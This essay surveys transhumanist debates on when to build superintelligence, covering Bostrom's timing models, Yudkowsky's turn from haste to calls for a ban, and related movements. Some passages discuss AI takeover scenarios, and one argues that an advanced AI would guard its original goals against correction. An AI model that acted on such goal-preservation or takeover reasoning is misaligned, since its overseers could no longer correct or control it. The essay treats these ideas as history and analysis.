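Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants the greatest total happiness should care almost exclusively about reducing existential risk. This makes the date of the singularity nearly irrelevant in itself, but people still have to work out whether going slower would be safer. Someone who believed, as Yudkowsky did in 2000, that nanotechnology would probably destroy the world while people waited could accept Bostrom's whole argument and still want to hurry.

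The figure of ten million years also depends on giving happiness in the distant future the same weight as happiness today. If its value falls by 1 per cent for each year of waiting, a one-year delay reduces the total by about 1 per cent, and a percentage point of safety is worth a delay of about one year. Bostrom noted that utilitarians usually reject such discounting. They have reason to, since it makes a person's suffering matter less merely because of the date. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers mostly use the phrase for the loss from extinction, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay.

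### If only existing people count

Many people do not believe that failing to create a happy person is a loss to anybody. Bostrom therefore considered what he called a person-affecting view, which holds that people's main duties are to those who already exist or will exist anyway. Extinction is still terrible on this view, because it cuts perhaps forty years from each of six billion lives. But it is then a disaster comparable to poverty or disease, and it no longer outweighs everything else.

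The argument changes again if some people now alive might survive to enjoy the future. Bostrom thought nobody was entitled to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent, because technological forecasters had such a poor record. The failed forecasts of the 1990s support him, since people who are bad at predicting when something will happen are probably also bad at predicting that it won't. Existing people have an enormous amount to gain, but only if they live long enough, so someone who cares about them must weigh the risk that they die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone.

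At the death rate Yudkowsky cited, a one-percentage-point risk of extinction is equivalent to about thirteen months of ordinary deaths. If only existing people count, the delay worth accepting to reduce the risk by one point therefore falls from ten million years to about thirteen months. Two people could agree on every fact about superintelligence and still want it at very different times if one cared about future generations and the other cared mainly about people alive today.

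### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky moved towards caution in stages. In January 2000 he was ready to create a superintelligence even if it might exterminate humanity. In June 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an almost book-length work on how to prevent that, and described the stakes as "simply, the future of humanity". He used "Friendly" for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however far it advances. He ruled out any method that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such methods would eventually fail. He also thought designers should assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

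Eliezer Yudkowsky did not want to give the AI a list of rules. He hoped that an ideal Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. As an example, he imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. An AI that understood this could find out the answer and choose correctly, even if its programmers belonged to the wrong party.

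This optimism also shaped his answer to a scenario much like Bostrom's, in which an AI destroys humanity while using the solar system to work on the Riemann hypothesis. He argued that everyone who hears the story knows the AI has behaved badly, so an AI that fully understood human judgement would know it too. But an AI could know what people would condemn without caring about it, just as a confidence trickster can understand his victims perfectly and still cheat them.

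By 2001, Yudkowsky had become cautious about the machine's goals but not about how soon it arrived. In his list of policies, he marked regulation and relinquishment of the research with a minus sign and selective support for Friendly AI with a plus.

Eliezer Yudkowsky explained what was wrong with his earlier belief in a series of autobiographical posts on *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. As a teenager he had reasoned that if morality is an objective fact, a superintelligence would discover it and act on it, and that if it isn't, nothing matters and nobody has anything to lose. Both halves of the argument fail, because a mind can discover what people call right without wanting to do it, and people have a great deal to lose whether or not morality is objective. In his account, he had been picturing the AI as a kind of person who would recognise goodness when it saw it. By about 2003 he thought of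 it as a process that steers the world towards whatever outcomes its design specifies, and he realised that his original project could have killed everyone.

He later described everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". He also came to defend Bostrom's 1998 claim that an advanced mind would keep its original goals. He argued that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because Gandhi doesn't want people to die. A mind that began with bad goals would protect them in the same way, so nobody could count on it to improve later.

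This change reversed Yudkowsky's argument for haste. In 2000 he had wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology. If friendliness took separate and difficult work, that work had to be finished before the rest of AI research succeeded, and every advance in computing helped careless projects as much as careful ones. By 2025 he and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, were calling for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, with no end date. According to Bostrom, they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, and suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could prepare the way, much like the re-engineered humans that Yudkowsky had passed over in 2000.

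### Bostrom's surgery

While Yudkowsky was calling for a ban, Bostrom published *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which argued for moving fairly quickly. He thought superintelligence was more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, since 170,000 people die every day. The paper surprised readers who knew him for *Astronomical Waste*, but it develops that article's argument about existing people. The same point appears in *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's notes on part of his 2014 book.

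He began with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, and live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

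$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

or when x is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. These figures show where life expectancy breaks even, which is not the same as an acceptable risk. Few people would toss a coin that would either double their remaining years or kill them on the spot, although this bet breaks even too.

People can also wait while researchers make the machine safer. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after it. The best time to launch is

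$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}.$$

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
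| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. If it falls quickly, it is soon low enough to launch, and if it hardly falls, people die during the wait while the launch becomes little safer. The formula implies that, whenever waiting is worthwhile, people should launch once the risk has dropped to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), however high it was at first. If the risk fell by 10 per cent a year, they would launch with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

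The model overstates deaths in the first years of waiting. Bostrom turned 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year, because most people will die when they are much older. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, using this lower rate in the formula lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to about 20. The correct wait is somewhere in between, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

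The total utilitarian of *Astronomical Waste* would wait far longer. If colonisation lasted a billion years and nothing else threatened humanity, that person would wait about 170 years for the same 50 per cent risk to fall. If other dangers carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction each year, the wait would drop to about 38 years. Even someone who would accept a ten-million-year delay for one percentage point of safety might therefore want superintelligence within a few decades, because safety work would eventually have little risk left to remove.

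Bostrom also tried weighting years by how soon they come and how good they are. With a 50 per cent risk falling by 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people care 3 per cent less about each later year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is again best to launch immediately. Nobody knows these numbers well enough to rely on any single date.

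His most practical suggestion was to move quickly until someone has built a machine capable of becoming a superintelligence, then pause briefly before using it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Until the machine exists, safety researchers have to guess what it will be like. Afterward they can test it and even use it to help them, so he expected safety research to advance very rapidly for weeks or months, then more slowly. The length of the pause should depend on what the tests show.

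He thought the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He also warned that a badly designed pause could push research into military projects or less cooperative countries, encourage cheating, or become permanent.

### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had long admired Bostrom, was alarmed. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) objected that Bostrom had considered only existing people, and only how long and how well they live, not what they want. He doubted that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also complained that Bostrom had written nothing about consent, and thought that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launched a superintelligence.

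The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. When a reader raised a similar point, Bostrom answered, correctly, that an analysis can inform a decision without settling who should make it. But a company that launches a superintelligence endangers even people who refused the risk, whereas a heart patient who accepts a risky operation endangers only one life.

Another reader applied the argument to earlier generations, who would have had to gamble everything on very slim chances of immortality and would probably have caused human extinction long ago. On a strictly person-affecting view, it is no loss that billions of later people would then never have lived. Bostrom had told an earlier commenter that he would not argue that this view was correct, only that it might form part of a more plausible one. He also admitted that he had put off a planned analysis of future generations' interests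 for later work "which might never get done". Häggström thought these qualifications let Bostrom distance himself from a reckless conclusion while still promoting it. The complaint is fair when applied to the paper's slogans, since policymakers are more likely to remember the surgery analogy than the restriction to existing people.

Some readers thought he had left out possible outcomes as well as people. One pointed out that a superintelligence might do something worse than kill everyone, such as help a few powerful people enslave the rest for ever. Taking such outcomes into account lowers the risk that existing people should accept.

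A commenter in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a copy of the discussion, returned to the Extropians' old alternative, cryonics. The commenter noted that Bostrom's argument works at least as well for cryonics, which offers a chance of a very long life without endangering anybody else. Bostrom agreed that better cryonics would be a reason to accept a later date. He thought existing methods had a decent chance of preserving people successfully, but that hardly anyone wanted them. In his model, if everyone had a cryonics contract and revival worked half the time, the wait would grow from 9.4 years to about 17. If revival worked one time in twenty, the wait would grow by only six months.

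He had more hope for medicine. If treatments were going to cut deaths from ageing by 90 per cent in five years' time, people could wait 50 years with fewer such deaths than ten years at the present rate would bring. The first five years would pass at the full rate and the other 45 at a tenth of it.

Others disputed the timing of the pause. In the model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a month of delay at the beginning reduces the accumulated risk enough to make survival about 12 per cent likelier. From about the sixteenth month, however, a pause does more harm than good, because people are already living with a dangerous model and have little risk left to prevent. The paper concedes that the result can reverse if stronger models make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects. Advocates of early and late pauses therefore disagree mainly about how much researchers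 can learn from weaker systems.

A few people fear any pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argued on 30 November that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would collapse if governments interrupted it, so a pause would probably mean never building superintelligence. But by the same account, Moore's law would continue after the investment collapsed. Cheaper computers would make another attempt easier each year, so a long delay is more likely. That would be a disaster for Ruth's mother, but much less of one for Daniel.

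## How the groups split and regrouped

The organisations that grew out of the Extropians' list quarrelled over politics, money and safety at least as much as over the timing of the singularity. Accounts of this history often divide transhumanists into a patient wing and an impatient one. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* describes a young Yudkowsky who found like-minded people on the list, thought them under-ambitious, and wanted the singularity "NOW". He was certainly in a hurry in 2000, but few of the people he argued with wanted to wait.

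In June 1999 Yudkowsky told the list that he and Hanson stood at "opposite ends of a spectrum", which supports the picture of two wings. He was answering Lee Daniel Crocker, a subscriber who considered Hanson a sceptic about the singularity and agreed with him. Crocker remembered a panel at the Extropians' 1997 conference where nearly everyone accepted that one intelligent being would invent a more intelligent one, and so on. He recalled that only Hanson had objected, on the grounds that economies, rather than isolated people, create things. Yudkowsky replied that economies create most things only because no single person can do much, and that a mind with the abilities of a whole economy would not need one.

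This was again a dispute about takeoff and had little to do with patience. It was also smaller than it seemed to people on the list. Yudkowsky thought an "average guy" would see two men arguing over a minor detail, since both expected gigantic upheavals.

### Whether an early date made politics pointless

Predicted dates could still have divided people by changing what they thought was worth doing. In October 1997 Clemmensen, who expected the singularity by 2006, complained that the list spent far too long on "irrelevant issues of economics and politics". He thought neither would change much before the singularity, because there was too little time "even if the event occurs in 2025".

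Yudkowsky's date, 2008, was nearly as early, but he disagreed. He argued that nanotechnology or improved human brains might exist for years before anyone built a much faster mind, and that the final year might be full of world-shaking events. If the singularity did not come until 2025, governments and economies would have had ample time to change drastically. He was right about that much, since the 28 years after their exchange included a global financial crisis and a pandemic.

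In 1993 Moravec did not expect robots to reason like people until about 2043, but he still dismissed the politics of the intervening decades because he cared only about what would remain in the long run. He told the journalist Mark Dery that year that the social and economic effects of his robots were "largely irrelevant", since people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel found the exchange somewhat disturbing.

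### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian philosopher, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 for people who shared the Extropians' hopes but not necessarily their politics. Its founding declaration gave no dates. It called for research into the long-term consequences of new technology and favored openness over bans. It also warned that technophobia might deprive people of the benefits, and that an accident or a war involving advanced technology might end intelligent life. Leading Extropians, including More, helped write it. Yudkowsky could have accepted nearly all of it in 2000.

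The association's members wanted to make transhumanism respectable, so they started an academic journal and wrote a long FAQ. James Hughes, a sociologist on the association's executive committee and later its executive director, attributes their wish for a separate body mainly to politics and manners in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002). He describes an Extropians' list full of vicious attacks on anyone who disagreed, and says some women left because of its adolescent, "hyper-masculine" style of argument. One visitor to a European conference was pleased to meet a socialist there and thought the discussion more refined than on the list.

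Hughes wanted transhumanists to use government to make sure that new technologies were safe and that poor people could get them. In January 2002, in a message announcing *The Politics of Transhumanism*, he told the Extropians that they would have to distance themselves from their anarcho-capitalist roots to win a larger audience. When he expanded the argument into a book, *Citizen Cyborg*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Trans-Human Expressway*, called it interesting "yet wrongheaded" and promised that libertarians would win the future.

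He also connected politics with predicted dates, arguing that the singularity appealed to libertarians because it would solve their problems without requiring collective action. His evidence included a poll of the Extropians' list from February and March 2002, in which 56 per cent of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists and another 15 per cent held other views that mostly favoured a minimal state. On average, respondents expected the next event that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" in 2017. Only 21 per cent expected no such event.

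The poll counts against the view that the Extropians were the patient wing, since they expected, on average, an upheaval within fifteen years. But the question allowed for a medical breakthrough as well as a superintelligence, and a few extreme answers can shift an average considerably. Hughes's theory also depends on the libertarians expecting earlier dates than the other subscribers, and the figures he gives don't show whether they did. The Extropians were also politically active. In 2001 Vita-More had announced a political action committee to defend biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI against opponents such as Bill Joy and Greenpeace.

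In three surveys that Hughes ran between 2003 and 2007, the association's left-wing members outnumbered its conservatives and libertarians by two to one. The Extropians' poll used different categories, but the political contrast between the groups is large, far more so than any difference they recorded over when the singularity would happen.

### SL4 and the end of the Extropy Institute

In 2001 Yudkowsky started SL4, the successor to his separate list of 1999. The name means "shock level 4", from a scale he had devised for how much future a person can contemplate calmly. Someone at level 1 is comfortable with virtual reality, at level 3 with nanotechnology and uploading, and at level 4 with the singularity. In April 2001 a subscriber recommended the new list to the Extropians for its discussions of open-source seed AI and of how the Singularity Institute should handle the press.

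The members of SL4 expected superintelligence early and mostly wanted to help build it, so the list was the nearest thing to a center for transhumanists impatient for the singularity. But its break with the Extropians was mild. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, invited the Extropians to the list's first live discussion, which ran on a server lent by the Extropy Institute. He described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list. Its members' complaint was about moderation, because they were tired of going over the basics with newcomers, and many people kept reading both lists.

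The Extropy Institute closed on 3 May 2006. In the closing letter, *ANNOUNCE*, Vita-More (2006) told members that the board had voted unanimously to close. The website version, Extropy Institute's *Next Steps* (2006), explains that the mission was "essentially completed". The goals in the letter were to develop a philosophy, encourage debate and build a culture of activists, and the institute could reach all of these without abolishing death, which its people had also hoped to do. Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* treated the announcement as a formality, made after the fact.

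For the last project of the supposedly patient wing, Vita-More and More now wanted to promote the Proactionary Principle, which More had written after a 2004 online summit on conservative opposition to new technology. *The Proactionary Principle* opens by calling people's freedom to innovate "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". More meant it as an argument against delay and a rival to the precautionary principle, under which people should hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe.

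Money mattered too. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More noted that he and Bell had started before Silicon Valley "gave millions to organizations that grew out of our movement". More later ran Alcor for about a decade.

### Thiel, Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute

Ten days after the closing letter, the first Singularity Summit met at Stanford University. The speakers included More, Bostrom, Drexler, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who opposed the whole project. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, provided much of the money. According to a history of OpenAI quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, Thiel began funding the Singularity Institute in 2005 and created the Summit with it and Kurzweil the next year. Over six years, the Summit grew into a prominent meeting place for AI researchers, transhumanists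 and surviving Extropians.

The three partners agreed on little except that the subject was important. Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence in 2029, through steady progress with mostly good results. Yudkowsky thought a single machine might suddenly surpass all humans, and he no longer assumed it would be benign. By then the Singularity Institute had turned from building a superintelligence to working out how anyone could build one safely. Thiel complained that technology had stagnated and wanted more technological progress.

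In 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened Singularity University on a NASA research campus in California, with backing from Google. It awarded no ordinary degrees. *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) describes entrepreneurs paying tens of thousands of dollars to learn about fast-moving technologies and meet investors. Training entrepreneurs makes sense if thousands of companies will bring about the singularity together, as Kurzweil believed, but very little sense if the first superintelligence decides everything. The difference between Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's predicted dates is too small to explain why Kurzweil founded a business school and Yudkowsky a research institute.

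By 2012 the Singularity Institute, which had set out to cause the singularity, no longer wanted the word in its name. That year it sold the name and the Summit to Singularity University and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The World Transhumanist Association, by then renamed Humanity+, split along another line. By Hughes's account, libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned together in 2009 to take over its board, and they replaced the left with allies such as Patri Friedman, a promoter of floating cities and a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman. Hughes was on the losing side and wrote with some bitterness about Thiel's money and the financial crisis. The libertarians and Singularitarians joined forces because both distrusted government and both had the same donor. Many of the libertarians were old Extropians, who should have had little in common with the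 Singularitarians if timing had been the main division.

Hughes offers one piece of evidence for a division over dates. He reports that most Singularitarians expected the singularity by 2050, while only a minority of transhumanists as a whole did. People who expected it early tended to gather in the same places, but they did not all want the same thing.

Some of them regrouped around LessWrong, a website about human reasoning that Yudkowsky started in 2009 with the support of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Yudkowsky had spent years failing to recruit people to his cause, and he decided he first had to teach them to think clearly about it. The programmer Wei Dai had founded a philosophical mailing list with many of the same readers, and he told them in *everything-list and the Singularity* that he now spent most of his online discussion time on LessWrong. The Singularity Institute grew faster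 once the site's essays had found an audience.

It also helped speed up the AI development it feared. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with inspiring a co-founder of DeepMind, later Google's main AI laboratory, and with helping the company reach Thiel, who invested. By 2025 Thiel was suggesting that the Antichrist might be somebody like Yudkowsky.

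### Two axes instead of one

Dividing people into patient and impatient combines the question of when they expect superintelligence with the question of whether they want to hasten or delay it. The table separates the two. Its rows are measured in years from when each person was writing.

| Expected wait | Wanted to hurry it | Neither | Wanted it slower, or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly within thirty years | Yudkowsky, 2000 | Clemmensen, 1996 | Vinge, 1993; Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 |
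| Thirty to fifty years | Moravec, 1993; More, 2002 | Kurzweil, 2005 | |
| Longer, or no date | More, 2026; many effective accelerationists | Hanson, 1998 | |

Some of these placements are rough. In 2002, More did not name a year, but Kurzweil put his own date and More's about five years apart. Kurzweil would move up a row if the table used his 2029 date instead of his 2045 one. Vinge hoped for a slow transition but thought nobody could arrange one.

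A single line can represent only the people on the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right: those who expect superintelligence soon and want it sooner, those in the middle, and those who expect it late and want it later. The last of these cells is empty because people who think superintelligence is a century away campaign about more immediate issues.

Vinge is the earliest person in the table who doesn't fit on the line. He expected the singularity soon and dreaded it, so he was neither impatient nor, in any useful sense, patient. Clemmensen gave a date earlier than almost anyone's, yet he saw little point in hurrying because he thought moderate efforts would make little difference. More, by contrast, wanted every kind of progress to go faster but disliked the idea of one sudden event. In 2012, 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* quoted his complaint that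 the singularity was "a little bit too 'singular'" and his remark that the surge he expected instead might later trail off.

Yudkowsky's change of mind is the clearest example of what the line leaves out. His sense of urgency didn't fade, but he went from trying to build the machine to trying to stop other people from building it. The table shows this as a move from left to right within the same row. On the line he moves from the impatient end to the patient one, which makes it look as if he had come to expect superintelligence later.

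The table's two axes are not enough to place Bostrom. He proposes moving quickly and then pausing, which puts him in each of the outer columns at different times, depending on how dangerous the machine looks. The table has no axis for danger, although Yudkowsky moved across it because of his concern about danger.

### The old list in 2025 and 2026

On 9 January 2026 More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky debated AI online, nearly thirty years after they first argued about it on the list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer firmly on More's side, reports the debate. Yudkowsky said that nobody can inspect how today's language models work, and that a superintelligence built the same way would kill everyone. He wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. If humanity survived, he would call the policy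 a success even if the policy started a conventional war.

He had been moving towards this for some time. In March 2023 he refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models because, as he wrote in TIME, it was "asking for too little to solve it". In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They don't claim to know when superintelligence will come, but they think people can be confident about how it would end.

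More replied that not building AI was dangerous, because everyone alive was dying of old age and AI could help. This had been the first premise of Yudkowsky's own case for haste in 2000. Other participants wanted several layers of imperfect safeguards, so that one would catch what another missed, and thought Yudkowsky was demanding perfection.

Max More has become less hopeful about dates. In *A conversation with Max More*, by Giulio Prisco, More doubts that language models will soon lead to superintelligence or solve a problem as hard as ageing. He expects regulation and culture to slow the spread of new technology, much as he told Kurzweil in 2002. Prisco, an old friend from the list, used to find the Extropians' dates unrealistically optimistic, but the progress of AI has made him far more hopeful.

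In August 2025 More published the essay *The Non-Singular Singularity* in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. A reader objected that American productivity had risen 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020, or about 2.1 per cent a year against 1.7. The reader argued that if the singularity were approaching, the second figure should be larger. The respondent, apparently More, agreed that the trend did little to support a smooth exponential, and said that AI might change this, "but so far we have seen no sign". He added that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend, which old figures can't rule out.

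This caution makes More's argument against a halt harder to assess. If language models are not the route to superintelligence, banning larger ones would prevent few deaths from AI and delay few cures. His argument about ageing is strong only against a ban broad enough to hold back the research that eventually finds the cure, which is the kind of ban Yudkowsky and Soares want.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a narrower proposal. Its statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public wants it. More than 30,000 people signed within days. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) called the ban futile and potentially dangerous. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz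 pointed out that many of the loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence for years. On their own forecasts, a sensible version of the ban would change almost nothing in the meantime. These opponents could reply that governments usually go further than the sensible version.

Hanson makes roughly that reply. He has argued since 2023 that fear of AI is mostly the usual fear of a strange future, and he opposes a pause. He wrote of earlier responses to big changes, "They've typically just blocked change indefinitely", and a reader of his blog asked for examples. Nuclear power in some countries would be one. Another reader asked whether he still expected machines to surpass people at everything within roughly the next century, which would be one of the latest dates in the dispute.

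Kurzweil has kept to his dates of 2029 and 2045, and repeated both in a 2024 book. In an interview shown before the January debate, he predicted that people would come to treat AI systems as conscious whether or not scientists had settled the question.

The Extropians' old discussion list still exists under another name, and its subscribers still disagree about when the singularity will happen. In April, John Clark wrote to several lists in *Human extinction outlook* (Clark, 2026) that the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, had moved their date for it from late 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Russell Standish answered that he would still bet on at least a decade, perhaps two, because AIs would have to improve themselves routinely and take over companies such as Intel, and they were still very expensive to run. Clark replied that machines had passed Kurzweil's test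 years early and were already building their successors. Standish suspected that people were confusing the singularity with human-level AI, which he thought had already arrived. He used "singularity" only for hyperbolic self-improvement by machines.

### Effective accelerationism

The effective accelerationists, usually written "e/acc", now call most loudly for speed. The movement began on Twitter in 2022. Its name plays on effective altruism, the charitable movement that had taken up Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's worries about AI. In 2023 *Forbes* identified the movement's best-known founder, who posted as "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. His company, Extropic, designs chips for AI.

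Verdon and his friends argue from thermodynamics that the physical world favours whatever captures and uses more energy, so life and civilisation tend to grow. They conclude that people should help them grow. This argument is very shaky, because even if physics does favour growth, people can still ask whether a particular kind of growth is good for them. The movement's founders also say they have no special loyalty to biological life, a position similar to Moravec's and to Yudkowsky's in 2000.

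Effective accelerationists also make a more ordinary argument. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto listed Verdon's pseudonym among its "patron saints", wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. The early Singularitarians and More had both made the same argument. But Yudkowsky once wanted a small team to build one carefully designed mind in private before anyone else could. Effective accelerationists want everybody to build as much as possible, and they trust competition to stop any one machine or government from taking control. They share the Singularitarians' urgency, but on this point they are closer to Hanson and to More's "spontaneous order".

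Hardly anyone on either side now thinks, as Clemmensen did, that there is too little time for politics. MIRI puts much of its effort into persuading governments to agree to a halt. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm, with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, launched a campaign fund of more than $100 million to support American candidates who oppose strict rules for AI.

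## Whether belief in the singularity is a form of millenarian religion

The people who came out of the Extropians' list disagreed about politics, dates and danger, but most expected machines to transform the world. Outsiders have often called this expectation a religion. CTNS, a Californian centre for theology and science, quotes the theologian William Grassie, who describes the singularity movement as "a kind of secular religion" with an apocalyptic and messianic vision. Critics usually mean, more specifically, that the belief is millenarian.

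Millenarianism takes its name from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. Scholars of religion use the word for any movement that expects an imminent, total and collective transformation of this world. The historian Norman Cohn gave the standard definition in *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, which lists five features of the salvation these movements expect. The Extropians and their successors expect a future with some of these features.

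| Feature | Beliefs that fit | Beliefs that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Collective: the faithful share it | Yudkowsky's rule of 2000 that Singularitarians must want the singularity for everybody | Benford's view that most of humanity would take no part |
| Terrestrial: it happens in this world, not in heaven | Nearly all of them | Hardly any, since even minds that leave for the stars stay in the physical universe |
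| Imminent: it comes soon and suddenly | Clemmensen's 2006 | More's gradual surge |
| Total: it makes life perfect, not just better | The "Apotheosis" Yudkowsky wanted his grandparents to reach | Hanson's economy, which grows much faster but is still an economy |
| Miraculous: supernatural powers help to bring it about | None | All of them |

Yudkowsky's views in 2000 match every row except the last, while More's and Hanson's match far fewer. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky now does, are better described as apocalyptic. They fall outside Cohn's definition because they predict an end without salvation.

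Believers and critics disagree most about whether the singularity would involve a miracle. Everyone in the table expected engineers, not God, to cause it. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes the superintelligence that AI pessimists fear as "a quasi-magical entity", which would make the event miraculous after all. That description is fair to anyone who credits a machine with unlimited powers but can't say how it would get them, though less fair to Good, who explained his steps clearly enough for others to find the weak one.

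### Waiting for it and building it

Hughes points out that most religious millennialists expect prophecy to unfold whatever people do, and that most Singularitarians think the same about technology. They consider wars, bans and energy crises unlikely to stop it. The futurist John Smart welcomes the resemblance. He expects people and computers to form a worldwide mind, which he compares to the "Omega Point" of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who thought humanity would eventually unite with God.

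Hughes puts the Singularity Institute in a separate, "messianic" category because its members acted instead of waiting. He calls their work a "semi-monastic" attempt to build a god that would protect humanity from bad machines, and a form of magical thinking. The charge of magical thinking goes too far. A few programmers who expect to write the most important program in history may be badly overconfident, but they are using an ordinary method, which is to write software.

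In his comment for Hanson's 1998 symposium, Yudkowsky wrote that the singularity happens to every civilisation that doesn't destroy itself first, and that no deliberate action could make humanity an exception. But he also wrote, "The Singularity is when we make it", and his T-shirts were printed with "Singularity 2005". He thought the event was close to certain but that people would determine its date. Some nineteenth-century missionaries reasoned similarly. They believed that Christ would return once every nation had heard the gospel, and that they could therefore hasten his return by preaching.

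### The insiders' own warnings

Transhumanists noticed the resemblance long before most scholars wrote about it. More said at the same symposium that the singularity combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". He took the idea's appeal as a reason to examine it more critically.

David Brin placed the idea in a longer history of attempts to reach a higher state. For most of the past, he wrote, people had tried prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. In the last century they had added a fourth method, which he called "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of getting there through knowledge and skill. His examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power, space colonies and the encryption of every message on the internet. He thought such hopes often came with contempt for ordinary society, which is "often unkind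 to bright philosophers, or nerds".

Brin then said that he believed in the singularity himself, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He meant that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save everyone. That is a good reason to hope for such growth but not to expect it. Brin's belief therefore rested on hope, like the beliefs of the clever people he had just described over a century.

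Broderick called the suggestion "profoundly suspect" because people had heard it before in prophecies of the Rapture, the moment when many American Protestants expect Christ to lift believers into heaven. He regretted that the forecasters' dates fell so close to those of the superstitious. He also wondered whether his Spike was a cargo cult, a movement that waits for outsiders' goods to arrive by supernatural means. But he thought science might deliver what religions had only promised, and he wanted "hard thinking and public dialogue" instead of reverence.

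Anders Sandberg thought the transcension, in which people turn into something unknowable, was the most dangerous version of the singularity because it was the most overwhelming. It was too easy to see as destiny, and people who saw it that way felt helpless. They then had no reason to work on safety, which could make a bad outcome more likely.

Of everything the Extropians wrote about the singularity, Yudkowsky's comment comes closest to theology, and it reads almost like an example of what the others feared. He warned readers that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity", and called its final stage the "Techno-Rapture". He assumed that moral questions have true answers and that superintelligences would find them. If there were a sound objection to their own existence, they would discover it and change or shut themselves down. If they exterminated somebody, he wrote, it would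 be for reasons so compelling that the victim, given the same intelligence, would agree. On that assumption no objection could count against his argument, because he had already assumed that the machines would think of it and answer it.

### Old hopes and new methods

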